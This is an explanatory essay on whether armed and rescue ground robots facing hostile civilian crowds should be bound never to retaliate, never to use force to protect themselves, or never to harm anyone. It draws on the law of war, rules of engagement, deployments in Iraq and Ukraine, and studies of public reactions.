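# Non-retaliation and non-harm as fixed rules for robots among hostile populations

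## Background: robots among people who may attack them

A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that drives itself or is driven by a remote operator. Armies use ground robots to carry supplies, search for bombs, watch roads and guard gates. In a war among civilians, this work brings the robots within reach of people who want them gone. Someone has to decide what a robot may do when those people attack it, and whether to set a fixed rule in advance or leave the decision to judgement at the time.

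At a hypothetical checkpoint on the edge of a town where foreign troops are fighting insurgents, a tracked robot with a machine gun stands a few metres in front of the barrier. Its operator sits behind a wall with a screen and a control unit, and four soldiers wait at the barrier. A crowd gathers, angry about a house raid the night before. Boys throw stones, and one stone breaks a camera. A man grabs the robot's antenna and starts to bend it. Further back, another man has something long under his coat, and the operator cannot tell whether it is a rifle or a length of pipe.

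People who argue about whether the robot may "shoot back" tend to confuse four kinds of force. Retaliation is force used after an attack to punish or deter, such as firing at the boy who broke the camera after he has dropped his last stone and turned for home. Defence of the machine is force against the man at the antenna while he is still bending it and only equipment is at risk. Defence of people begins when the man in the coat points a rifle at the soldiers or a shopkeeper. Both kinds of defence are self-defence in the military sense, which means using necessary and proportionate force to stop an attack that is under way or imminent. The fourth kind, an attack on a lawful target, requires no threat. If the man in the coat is a fighter in the insurgents' armed group, the law of war lets soldiers attack him on that basis, whatever he is doing at the gate.

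The same burst of fire can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on facts that no camera shows. Suppose somebody shoots at the robot, misses and runs. Firing after him is an attack on a lawful target if he belongs to the armed group, but it is retaliation, and probably a crime, if he is a shopkeeper with a grudge who has thrown the gun away.

### What soldiers at the gate work with

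Counterinsurgency is a campaign against armed rebels who live among civilians and depend on their support or silence. Civilians who throw stones are therefore among the people whose support both sides want, and the US Army's counterinsurgency manual advises troops to accept more risk and use less force. The rebels are also hard to identify. In *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper against arming ground robots, US Army lieutenant colonel Shay (2010) points out that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan wore no uniforms and behaved like civilians most of the time.

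Force protection means measures to keep one's own troops from being killed or wounded. A robot in front of the barrier is a form of force protection because it stands where a soldier would otherwise stand. Protecting troops can take priority over the mission. Shay recounts a West Point panel where an officer back from the Balkans told cadets that he assured his men daily there was nothing there "worth one of them dying for". His battalion commander supported him and said the guidance came from higher headquarters.

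Rules of engagement are orders that set when, against whom and how far soldiers may use force. They are often stricter than the law. Many of them, including the standing rules of the United States, allow self-defence against a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is imminent. Hostile intent is harder to judge, especially in a country where many households keep a rifle. Aiming a rifle at a soldier is strong evidence of it there, but merely carrying one is not. Soldiers have to judge from a person's posture, distance and direction, and from what the people nearby are doing.

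The sources disagree about whether a robot makes those signs easier or harder to read. Shay argues that the operator sees worse than a soldier on the spot, because the cameras have lower resolution and a smaller field of view than the eye, and an operator close to the action must also watch for his own safety. But Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, quotes a soldier who could use an armed robot's cameras to read name tags at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a weapon was set to fire or to safe. Both accounts may be accurate. A zoom lens shows one man's hands in detail but very little of the crowd around him, so it helps most once the operator knows whom to look at.

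Escalation of force is a fixed sequence of warnings and lesser measures to try before lethal force. At a checkpoint, it might start with signs and lights, followed by a shouted order, a dazzling laser, a warning shot, and finally a shot at a person. Soldiers may skip steps when an attack leaves no time for them. A robot has an advantage here because its operator can wait when only the robot is in danger. Singer gives the extreme example of a robot that enters a room and fires only at someone who has fired first. A soldier who did the same would risk being killed by the first shot.

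### What the law already settles

The basic rule on civilians stands in Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Civilians have protection from attack unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol II, which covers certain civil wars, contains the same rule in Article 13(3), and states outside the treaties generally accept the principle as custom, though they argue over its details. The words "for such time" matter a great deal at the gate. A civilian who takes up a rifle and fires loses protection while he does so; once he has stopped for good and gone home, soldiers may arrest him and a court may try him, but nobody may shoot him for what he did. (Whether wrecking a military robot counts as direct participation is a separate and harder question.)

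In the law of war, "reprisal" has a narrower meaning than retaliation. It is a normally unlawful act that one side commits in answer to the other side's violation, to force it back into compliance. Article 51(6) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on civilians by way of reprisal. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and has objected that its ban on reprisals removes a deterrent. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1998 but reserved the right to take measures that the article otherwise prohibits if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on British civilians. Germany and Italy declared more vaguely that they would react to grave violations by whatever means international law allows.

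The dispute over reprisals is narrower than it seems. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which binds both the United States and the United Kingdom, separately prohibits reprisals against the civilians it protects, including most inhabitants of occupied territory. Legally, most counterinsurgencies are civil wars in which foreign troops help a government, and the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the parties to such wars have no right of reprisal. Even the British reservation allows reprisals only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. None of this could authorise a corporal or a robot to fire on a boy because of a broken camera.

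### Three rules to compare

A hard constraint is a limit on action that no expected benefit can outweigh. The contrast is with a cost that a planner trades against other goals. Let *B(a)* stand for the benefit a robot expects from an action *a*, and *H(a)* for the injury it expects to cause by it. A robot that trades the two picks the action with the highest value of

*B(a) − w × H(a)*,

where *w* is the weight its designers give to an injury. If *w* is 1,000 points and a blocked convoy loses 5 points a minute, then a delay of more than 200 minutes outweighs one expected injury, and the robot has reason to push through the crowd. Under a hard constraint the robot first strikes out every action for which *H(a)* is above zero and compares only what remains. No delay is ever long enough.

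Taken literally, that would stop a heavy vehicle from moving at all near people, because no sensor gives certainty. Engineers therefore often use a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of the forbidden outcome. They can place either kind of limit in an ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed use of force against written rules and blocks any that would break them. *H(a)* counts only injuries the robot itself causes, so a constraint of this form does not require the robot to rescue anyone.

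Three possible constraints recur in arguments about robots among hostile people. The first is that the robot never retaliates. The second is that it never uses force to protect itself as a piece of equipment, though it may move away, sound a siren or call for help. The third and most demanding is the non-harm rule, which forbids the robot to injure any person, whatever that person is doing. The three rules give different results at the checkpoint. In the table, "permits" means only that the rule does not forbid the action; the law and the rules of engagement still apply.

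| At the checkpoint | Never retaliate | Never use force to protect the machine | Never harm anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy who broke the camera is walking home | Forbids force | Forbids force meant to spare the robot a next time; does not cover pure punishment | Forbids injuring him |
| A man is bending the antenna | Permits force to stop him | Forbids force | Forbids injuring him; permits harmless ways of blocking him |
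| A man points a rifle at a soldier | Permits force | Permits force | Forbids injuring him |
| A known insurgent fighter walks past, unarmed | Permits force | Permits force | Forbids injuring him |

On paper, the ban on retaliation adds little to an army's obligations, since it mostly repeats existing law on the treatment of civilians. Forbidding robots to use force to defend themselves means that more of them will be lost. The non-harm rule can lead to deaths among the people the robot was sent to protect, and most of the serious disagreement is about those deaths.

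### The machines so far

Who has to follow such a rule depends on who controls the robot. Shay calls a robot tele-operated when a person directs its movements over a communications link, and autonomous when its own processor turns sensor data into action without human intervention. A semi-autonomous robot is between the two. A person directs it, but it handles some behaviour itself, such as stopping four inches short of a wall whatever the operator commands. For a tele-operated gun, the rule can be an order to a soldier, with or without a software lock. An autonomous gun has no soldier at the trigger, so the rule has to be built into the machine.

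The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. Singer puts the number there at 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Shay, drawing on a Pentagon planning document, gives at least 6,000 for Iraq and Afghanistan together, so the two writers presumably counted different things. Nearly all the robots were unarmed. Soldiers used them to examine roadside bombs and look inside caves, tunnels and buildings. The two common models, the PackBot and the Talon, weighed roughly 40 to 100 pounds and moved at about a jogging pace.

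Each robot needed its own operator, who was seldom far away. In a town he had to stay within a few dozen yards, because concrete and steel weaken the radio signal. Control from another continent would have failed because of the delay. Shay estimates that the satellite link adds half a second between an event and the robot's response, in which time a robot at a slow walking pace covers 18 inches, enough to run into a bomb around a corner. At the checkpoint, an attack on a robot of this type may therefore also be an attack on the soldier a few dozen yards behind it.

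The US Army tried an armed version in June 2007, when it sent three robots called SWORDS to Iraq. SWORDS was a Talon with a gun mount in place of its gripping arm. A soldier watched through five cameras and controlled the robot by radio or fibre-optic cable. The 3rd Infantry Division used the three robots for surveillance and guard duty. According to Shay, the Army stopped the trial before the robots had fired a shot and never publicly explained why. A deputy project manager told *Popular Mechanics* that technical issues remained, that SWORDS had no current funding and that nobody had yet used its gun in combat. Singer lists sniping among the things SWORDS had done, which seems to conflict with the manager's account, but the project office had more direct knowledge of the robots.

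Soldiers in Iraq also armed a $5,000 scouting robot called the MARCBOT. Singer describes a unit that fixed Claymore mines, which spray steel balls, to the robot and drove it down alleys where the soldiers suspected an ambush. He thinks this was probably the first ground robot to wound or kill someone. The soldiers added the weapons themselves, so no restraint in the design of SWORDS could have applied to the MARCBOT.

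By late 2026, the largest documented use of robots among people who may attack them was in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Small Russian attack drones had made the ground near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and almost every Ukrainian brigade had a robot unit. Griessel wrote in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) that 50,000 machines might be delivered that year. Russia also uses ground robots, but how many is uncertain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff's separate count since 2022 was 3,213 on 23 November, a mismatch Vivdych noted in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026).

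Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies and people. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2 percent are combat. It also describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him out alive. By continuing to send robots, the army showed that it valued his life more than the machines. The same types of robot now bring civilians out of contested ground, according to *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026).

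Armed use is rarer but no longer experimental. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets. Bidochko describes the gun as remotely operated, with AI-assisted aiming. In November, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express relayed the account from Russian sources in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack.

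Operators still steer most of Ukraine's ground robots, but a long drive without one made news at the end of November. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres by itself on a route its crew had scanned beforehand, which left the crew free to watch for mines and drones. All of this evidence comes from a front between two armies, where drones, mines and soldiers destroy the robots. It shows how common the robots have become, but very little about how they fare in a crowd.

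American plans lean further towards autonomy. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded a production contract worth about $20 million for vehicles that Seck called fully autonomous (*USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, 2026). They are for air defence units (Williams, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*, 2026), so they may not be used to guard gates. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has gone further in trials, where four autonomous vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*). The Army's next trials are more modest and will test supply-hauling robots in Minnesota (Peck, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, 2026).

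The plan that most resembles the checkpoint case is a joint demonstration that the Pentagon scheduled for October 2026 in North Dakota. Harper reports in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (2026) that the organisers asked for robots that could do at least one of several jobs, including "force protection and perimeter security". The desirable capabilities he lists are obstacle avoidance, mobility on rough ground and software that connects to military networks, and none of them concerns what the robot should do when somebody throws a stone.

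## What a robot may do when only the robot is attacked

A man who bends a robot's antenna at a checkpoint puts nobody in danger. The worst immediate outcome is that the army loses the robot. Somebody has to decide whether the army may hurt him to prevent that.

### Why a machine can wait

The case for refusing is that self-defence permits a person to injure or even kill an attacker because the attacker threatens somebody's life or body. A robot is not alive, so nobody can claim self-defence when only the robot is attacked, and any justification for hurting the attacker has to come from the robot's value as property.

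Armies let soldiers fire before they are sure of a threat, because waiting can kill them. A robot that waits risks only damage, so it can hold its fire after the first shot while its operator finds out who fired and at what.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the probability that the man in the coat is about to fire. Assume that his shot would kill a soldier and that the soldier could prevent it by killing him first. If a soldier's life and an innocent stranger's life count equally, and a real attacker's life counts for nothing, shooting first does less expected harm once *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means above 50 percent. Now put a robot in the soldier's place and let its loss count for *v* lives. Shooting first does less harm only if

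*p × v > 1 − p*, or *p > 1 / (1 + v)*.

If the robot is worth a hundredth of a life, the operator has to be 99 percent sure before shooting. Even that threshold is too low, because it gives the attacker's life no weight. If his life counts for more than a hundredth of a stranger's, no degree of certainty is enough to justify shooting.

The two arguments lead to different rules. Under the argument from doubt, the operator should hold fire until he is sure, whereas under the argument from value he should hold fire even when he is sure, provided that only the machine is at risk.

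In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Arkin gives six reasons for thinking that autonomous robots could one day behave better in war than soldiers do. The first is that armed robots do not need self-preservation as a foremost drive, "if at all", and a commander can sacrifice them where that is appropriate. They therefore have no need to shoot before they are sure of a target. Arkin does not say that a robot should let an attacker destroy it once it has identified the attacker with certainty, and the software he designed is for robots that do use lethal force.

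Another of Arkin's reasons concerns retaliation. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq, about 10 percent of whom said they had mistreated noncombatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, and the report linked ethical violations to combat experience, particularly the loss of a team member. A unit that loses a robot has nobody to avenge, which should remove one cause of such violations. But soldiers can grow attached to a robot that has saved their lives, which may weaken this effect.

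*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, reaches a similar point from the ethics of war. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also take precautions to reduce it, even at some risk to themselves. Lin and colleagues find no clear answer in Walzer to how much risk a human soldier must accept. They think the requirement should be easier to meet with "literally selfless robots". An army can decide how much danger to accept for a machine largely based on how many machines it can afford.

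But Lin and colleagues also doubt that holding fire is practical. A robot costs the public from $100,000 to millions of dollars, which they suggest may justify letting it defend itself against a civilian who threatens to destroy it. They also worry that people could trap a ground robot intact and then copy or reprogram it, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before an enemy captures them. They conclude that the army may need a compromise between sparing people and sparing the robot.

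The point about cost is weak because a high price makes a loss worse but doesn't justify shooting someone, just as nobody may shoot a vandal because a statue was expensive. Capture is more serious, since whoever takes an armed robot gets a machine gun. But that is a danger to people, and the operator can usually reduce it without hurting anyone by locking the gun, erasing the software or driving away. Lin and colleagues object that an enemy could exploit a switch that shuts the robot down. This is possible, but the enemy would then have a disabled robot instead of a working weapon.

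John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed a compromise in which robots target only weapons, not the people holding them. A man who refuses to put down his rifle would then risk injury when the robot disables it. Critics reply that a robot may not be able to hit the weapon without hitting the person, or may mistake a child's ice cream cone for a gun. The proposal also doesn't help when a man bends the robot's antenna with his hands, because there is no weapon to target.

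### The robot as bait

Hilliker (2010), in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, repeats a remark that Singer collected from a soldier who operated SWORDS, the armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq. The soldier said that the robot does not care when people shoot at it, and added, "Indeed, it would like you to shoot at it." The soldiers can then identify the shooter as a valid target and engage him. Hilliker takes this as an example of patience. A robot has no urge or legal duty to defend itself, so even while bullets hit it, it can hold fire until the identification is certain.

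The remark supports waiting, but this soldier wants the robot to be attacked so that he has someone to shoot, which makes the robot bait. Using a decoy against enemy fighters is an old and generally lawful tactic. In a town, however, the people who attack the robot may include a teenager with his father's rifle who would never have fired at a person. If the soldier becomes certain who fired only after the boy has gone home, shooting him is retaliation.

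A ban on using force "to protect the machine" does not cover the SWORDS operator, who was not trying to protect it. Under a stricter rule, an attack on the robot alone would never justify firing at the attacker, whatever the purpose. Soldiers could still attack a fighter whom they had identified in some other way. The drawback is that the clearest sign that a man is a fighter is often that he is firing. A commander who finds the stricter rule too restrictive could keep the narrower one and separately forbid using robots to draw fire where civilians live.

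### Equipment, units and orders

In law, a military robot is equipment, like a truck, so it has no right of self-defence. Any right to defend it belongs to the people who use it. The usual basis would be unit self-defence, a commander's authority to protect his unit. Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, quotes the traditional American definition, which covers the defence of "a particular US force element" and other US forces nearby. He notes that it does not usually extend to non-military people and property. That exclusion does not apply to a military robot, which a platoon could plausibly call part of the force element. Under the unclassified part of the 2005 American standing rules, force used to impede the mission of US forces is also a hostile act, so even blocking the robot's path by force might qualify.

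The question seems to have received little attention from specialists. Two Australian air force lawyers, Henderson and Cavanagh, ended a series of blog posts on the subject in 2014 with *Unit Self-Defence*. Henderson then asked a commenter whether the commenter's draft article dealt with force to defend the drone itself. The commenter said it did not and asked for Henderson's thoughts, but the exchange about drones ended there.

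Even if unit self-defence does cover the robot, it permits only force that is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Trumbull imagines a mob outside a foreign air base. People throw rotten fruit and stones, then petrol bombs that injure several guards. The base commander calls the local police, who are slow to come, and the guards eventually use tear gas and detain people holding cans of gasoline. Trumbull regards the petrol bombs as a clear hostile act, but the guards in his example use no greater force, even after people have been injured. More force than that would be hard to justify against a crowd that has burned a robot and hurt nobody.

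Rules on deadly force usually allow shooting to protect property only when people's lives depend on it. The United Nations' 1990 principles on firearms, which also apply to soldiers doing police work, allow officers to fire at people essentially only to prevent death or serious injury. American military rules also allow deadly force to stop the theft or sabotage of property that the Pentagon has designated as vital to national security or that is inherently dangerous, such as weapons. An armed robot might count as inherently dangerous property if someone were about to steal its gun, but a supply robot carrying bottled water would not.

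The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains a wider exception. Under Article 31(1)(c), a person accused of a war crime may plead that he was defending property "essential for accomplishing a military mission" against an imminent and unlawful use of force, provided he acted reasonably and in proportion to the danger to the property. Because this is a defence for someone on trial, it does not permit an army to authorise such force in its orders. It would also be difficult to apply it to a robot that the unit could replace the next morning.

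A government that wants its robots to hold fire must have the authority to order it. In the United States, the standing rules probably allow such an order, although commanders have both a right and an obligation to exercise unit self-defence, which seems to rule it out. The rules let unit commanders limit individual self-defence by members of their unit, so commanders can presumably also order those members not to fire in defence of a robot.

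Australian doctrine is more flexible because it lets orders modify or cancel unit self-defence. Waters, an Australian naval officer, thinks this is dangerous because a frigate captain could have to take the first hit from a missile that the ship cannot survive. He recalls students of naval warfare who kept choosing to take the hit and ask for wider permissions. Waters wants Australia to recognise unit self-defence as an inherent right. His argument is strong for a frigate with a crew but much weaker for an empty robot, because only the robot would be lost.

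Lawyers disagree about where the right of unit self-defence comes from. Trumbull derives it from international custom, while Henderson and Cavanagh regard unit self-defence as a concept in rules of engagement that combines delegated state authority, a reminder of criminal law and an order to act. The disagreement has little practical effect here, because on either view a state may tell its forces to use less force than the law allows.

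The man at the antenna may himself be able to claim self-defence. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), a paper on robots in civilian life, points out that courts judge self-defence partly by how people normally behave. Stepping back, for example, shows that a person has stopped fighting. Robots have no such widely understood signals, so the paper proposes a lower standard for justified self-defence against a robot than against a human. A man who hits a tracked machine because it has turned towards him may be frightened, and he cannot tell from its movements whether it is about to stop.

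### Does smashing a robot make a civilian a target?

Besides defence, another legal basis for using force is the rule that civilians lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
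- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow from the act in one causal step, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one side in the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Smashing a military robot easily meets the causation condition. It will often meet the harm condition too, since under the guidance that covers sabotage and unarmed interference with logistics. The nexus condition is the hardest to establish. It depends on the objective purpose of the act, not on the civilian's feelings, and the guidance excludes riots in which people mainly want to show their anger at the authorities. In doubtful cases, soldiers must presume that a civilian is still protected from attack.

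| What the civilian does | Military harm? | Belligerent nexus? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy angry about the house raid breaks a camera with a stone | Perhaps | Doubtful | Keeps protection |
| A man wrecks the robot so that insurgents can rush the gate | Yes | Yes | Loses protection while he does it |
| A thief takes the battery to sell | Yes | No | Keeps protection |
| A man hits the robot because it is about to run over his brother | Perhaps | No | Keeps protection |

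Soldiers may treat a man who helps the insurgents by wrecking the robot as a lawful target while he is doing it, even if he is unarmed and nobody is near the robot. The guidance adds that even children below the legal age of recruitment can lose their protection in this way. It also says that soldiers should use no more force than they need, which would normally mean arresting an unarmed man if they safely can. Some of the experts the Red Cross consulted rejected that limit, and on their reading the soldiers could shoot him even if they could safely arrest him.

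A rule against using force to protect the robot itself would forbid that shot, so it is stricter than the law in this case. Because its supporters cannot say that they are only applying the Geneva Conventions, they have to show that the restraint is worth the robots that will be lost.

### How people judge a machine that hits back

One reason for restraint is that bystanders may judge a robot's violence more harshly than a soldier's. The most direct evidence comes from *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), which used a spoof video of engineers tormenting a humanoid robot until it turns on them. The film-makers had recorded a human actor and then drawn the robot over his movements, so two versions showed the same actions, one with a human victim and one with a robot.

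Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people online. They removed 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, which left 127. Each participant saw either the human or the robot as the victim throughout. Participants watched 14 clips of abuse in random order, then two in which the victim fought back, and rated each action on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

People rated the abuse almost the same in both versions, 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, but they rated fighting back lower when the robot did it. The human's response averaged 3.74, just short of "discretionary", and the robot's averaged 2.99, which is "frowned upon". A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). People also saw the robot's blows as more abusive, and statistically this perception accounted for the whole gap.

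Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no equal right to defend themselves, much as many people think about animals. People may also expect a machine to be more rational than a human, or may find a violent robot frightening. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It also did not distinguish stopping an attack from punishing one, and it was set in a workshop, with no war or soldiers. The difference between robot and human explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings. The result supports caution about robots that hit back, but a commander could not use it to predict how a town would react.

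In a newer experiment, reported in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of a spider-like robot, a two-footed one and a humanoid being physically mistreated. The results suggest that how human a robot seems determines whether people give it moral consideration at all. A tracked machine with a gun looks nothing like a person, so it would probably get less sympathy if attacked than the humanoid in the spoof video.

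Some people accept a robot that answers back. In a small study of service robots, *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), one participant said that robots have no feelings and should stay polite even to rude people. Others made an exception for robots that serve as guards. One thought a rude reply more acceptable from a robot than from a human server, since people might otherwise think they could be rude "because the robot cannot do anything". Officers have a similar worry about undefended machines, although gunfire is far more serious than rudeness.

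In a 2007 online survey with 430 usable responses, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked a broader question: in which roles would people accept a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot, if both robots were bound by the same rules as the soldier? For crowd control, 78 percent accepted the soldier, 54 percent the controlled robot and 30 percent the autonomous robot. Among people with no military, policymaking or robotics background, only 21 percent accepted the autonomous robot. For reconnaissance, 91 percent accepted the soldier and nearly as many, 85 percent, accepted the autonomous robot. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people dislike robots in roles that they expect to involve force against noncombatants.

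Guard duty was among the most acceptable roles, averaging 83 percent across soldiers and robots. Crowd control was the least acceptable, at 54 percent. A robot at a checkpoint may have to do both, because a crowd can form where it is standing guard.

The sample was far from representative, because people had to ask to take part and 54 percent of those who completed the survey had done robotics research. Moshkina and Arkin also wrote to 268 state legislators, of whom 13 replied. The survey is nearly twenty years old, and it did not ask whether a robot may use force to save itself. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, observational studies often find that the public opposes autonomous weapons, while experiments in the United States find that support depends on the context. Many of those experiments used "terrorist" targets,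 which may have raised approval. None of this research shows what people who live beside the checkpoint think, and their opinion matters most.

### How armies answer the loss of a machine

Most cases in which governments have had to decide what a lost machine is worth involve aircraft. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts how Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that had cost about $130 million, on 20 June 2019. The United States prepared air strikes on Iranian sites, but President Trump called them off shortly before they were due. He wrote the next day that a general had told him 150 people would probably die, and that this was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

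One president's decision could have many causes. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the idea more systematically. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan, an American ally. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

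All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If exactly three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that those three would be the ones that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35. The discussions also differed. A participant in a drone game joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" His team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

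Death explained part of the difference, but apparently not all of it. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Russia's response to Turkey in 2015 fits this pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The American response to North Korea in 1969 fits less well. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane, and the United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon ordered no strike.

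This evidence is about officers facing a foreign state, which is a different problem from a boy throwing a stone. But it suggests that soldiers will not find it unnatural to leave a machine unavenged. They need much less self-control to obey an order not to retaliate for a lost robot than one not to retaliate for a dead friend. The drone teams still responded to the loss by proposing diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher state of alert and a show of force, and one team threatened to strike if it happened again.

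Replacing soldiers with robots may lead attackers to target civilians instead. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, starts from the theory that fighting settles disputes partly by showing how much each side is willing to suffer. If machines replace soldiers, a battle causes less suffering and shows less about either side's resolve. Gartzke expects wars to become more frequent and less decisive, and the temptation to attack civilians to grow, because a side that wants to cause pain has to inflict it away from the battlefield. At the checkpoint, insurgents who learn that burning robots achieves nothing may instead attack the interpreter who lives in the town or the shopkeeper who sells bread to the soldiers.

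Gartzke offers this as an initial theory and notes that no war without human combatants exists to test it. His argument also concerns replacing soldiers with robots, whatever rules the robots follow. Allowing a robot to shoot in its own defence would not protect the interpreter.

### Do machines that nobody avenges invite more attacks?

If people know that an army will not use force to save a robot, some will probably attack robots more often. Lin-Greenberg accepts this and reports that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect no retaliation, which he says he demonstrated in another war game. Several of his drone teams had the same worry, and one participant said an "adversary will take advantage if we don't do anything".

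The objection is sound, but it supports less force than it seems to. At most it supports force during the attack, since the law already forbids shooting a civilian who has stopped attacking. Under a rule against such force, attackers can still be arrested and tried, and that prospect can deter people too. Everyday exploitation, such as boys learning that a supply robot always stops for them, calls for practical remedies more than for shooting.

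Deterrence by force also depends on hitting the right person. In Lin-Greenberg's game, everyone knew which country had fired the missile. In a crowd, the operator may see only an arm and a stone. If the shot hits the wrong boy, people learn that the danger comes from standing near the robot, not from throwing stones at it.

An army can estimate the cost of the extra losses. If restraint led a unit to lose ten more robots a year, replacing them would cost $1 million at $100,000 each, the lowest price Lin and colleagues give. A rich army can afford that, and cheaper robots would reduce the bill. Ukrainian troops lost six robots trying to rescue one soldier and then sent a seventh. The choice is harder for an army with only a few robots. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more harshly once repeated losses seriously weaken their ability to operate, and he thinks states with small fleets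 may reach that point sooner.

At the checkpoint, that point comes when the unit has no spare robot and a soldier has to stand in front of the barrier again. His life then depends, in a sense, on the machines that the crowd destroyed last week. But that danger is still in the future, so it does not make the man at the antenna a lethal threat. It would be different if the robot were carrying a wounded patient, because attacking it would immediately endanger the patient.

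## What a robot may do when people are in danger

A robot is carrying a wounded soldier who cannot move back from a firefight. A gunman on a ridge can see that the robot is evacuating a casualty and shoots at it anyway, which is a war crime. If the robot has a gun, it may be able to stop the gunman by shooting him, but a non-harm rule forbids this, and the soldier may die as a result.

The rule applies only to the robot, so any soldier within range may still shoot the gunman. But armies want rescue robots mainly for places too dangerous for soldiers, so often no soldier will be within range.

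### Arming a rescue robot

The First Geneva Convention, which covers wounded soldiers on land, forbids attacks on medics and their patients. Medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients without losing this protection. Retter (2024) argues in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield* that rescue robots should have the same permission. One of her examples is the Battlefield Extraction-Assist Robot, which can carry a casualty to safety. An operator controls it, but there are plans to make it more autonomous, so Retter assumes a robot that decides for itself when to use force.

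She argues for defending a patient because his life is at stake and he may be too badly hurt to defend himself. The Convention also requires the parties to a conflict to protect the wounded, which means coming to their defence as well as not attacking them.

Force is harder to justify when the robot is carrying nobody. Medics may defend themselves because nobody can expect them to sacrifice their lives to an unlawful attack, but a robot has no life to defend. Retter instead justifies force by the needs of future patients. The Convention protects empty ambulances, and medics who are between patients, because the wounded will need them later. A robot that survives an attack can likewise rescue someone else, so she concludes that it may use force to protect itself.

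This second argument is weaker. The rules on empty ambulances forbid the enemy to attack them, but they do not establish that anyone may kill to save one. The number of future patients at stake also depends on whether the army has spare robots. Suppose a rescue robot would save five more lives before it wore out. If another robot can replace it tomorrow, only casualties who cannot wait until then would die because of its loss, and there may be far fewer than five of them.

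Retter would let the robot shoot only as a last resort. The robot should wait until somebody fires, instead of trying to predict an attack. It should move between the patient and the gunman, then warn him and try non-lethal force before it shoots to kill. The robot can take these steps because it is tougher than a medic and has no drive to preserve itself.

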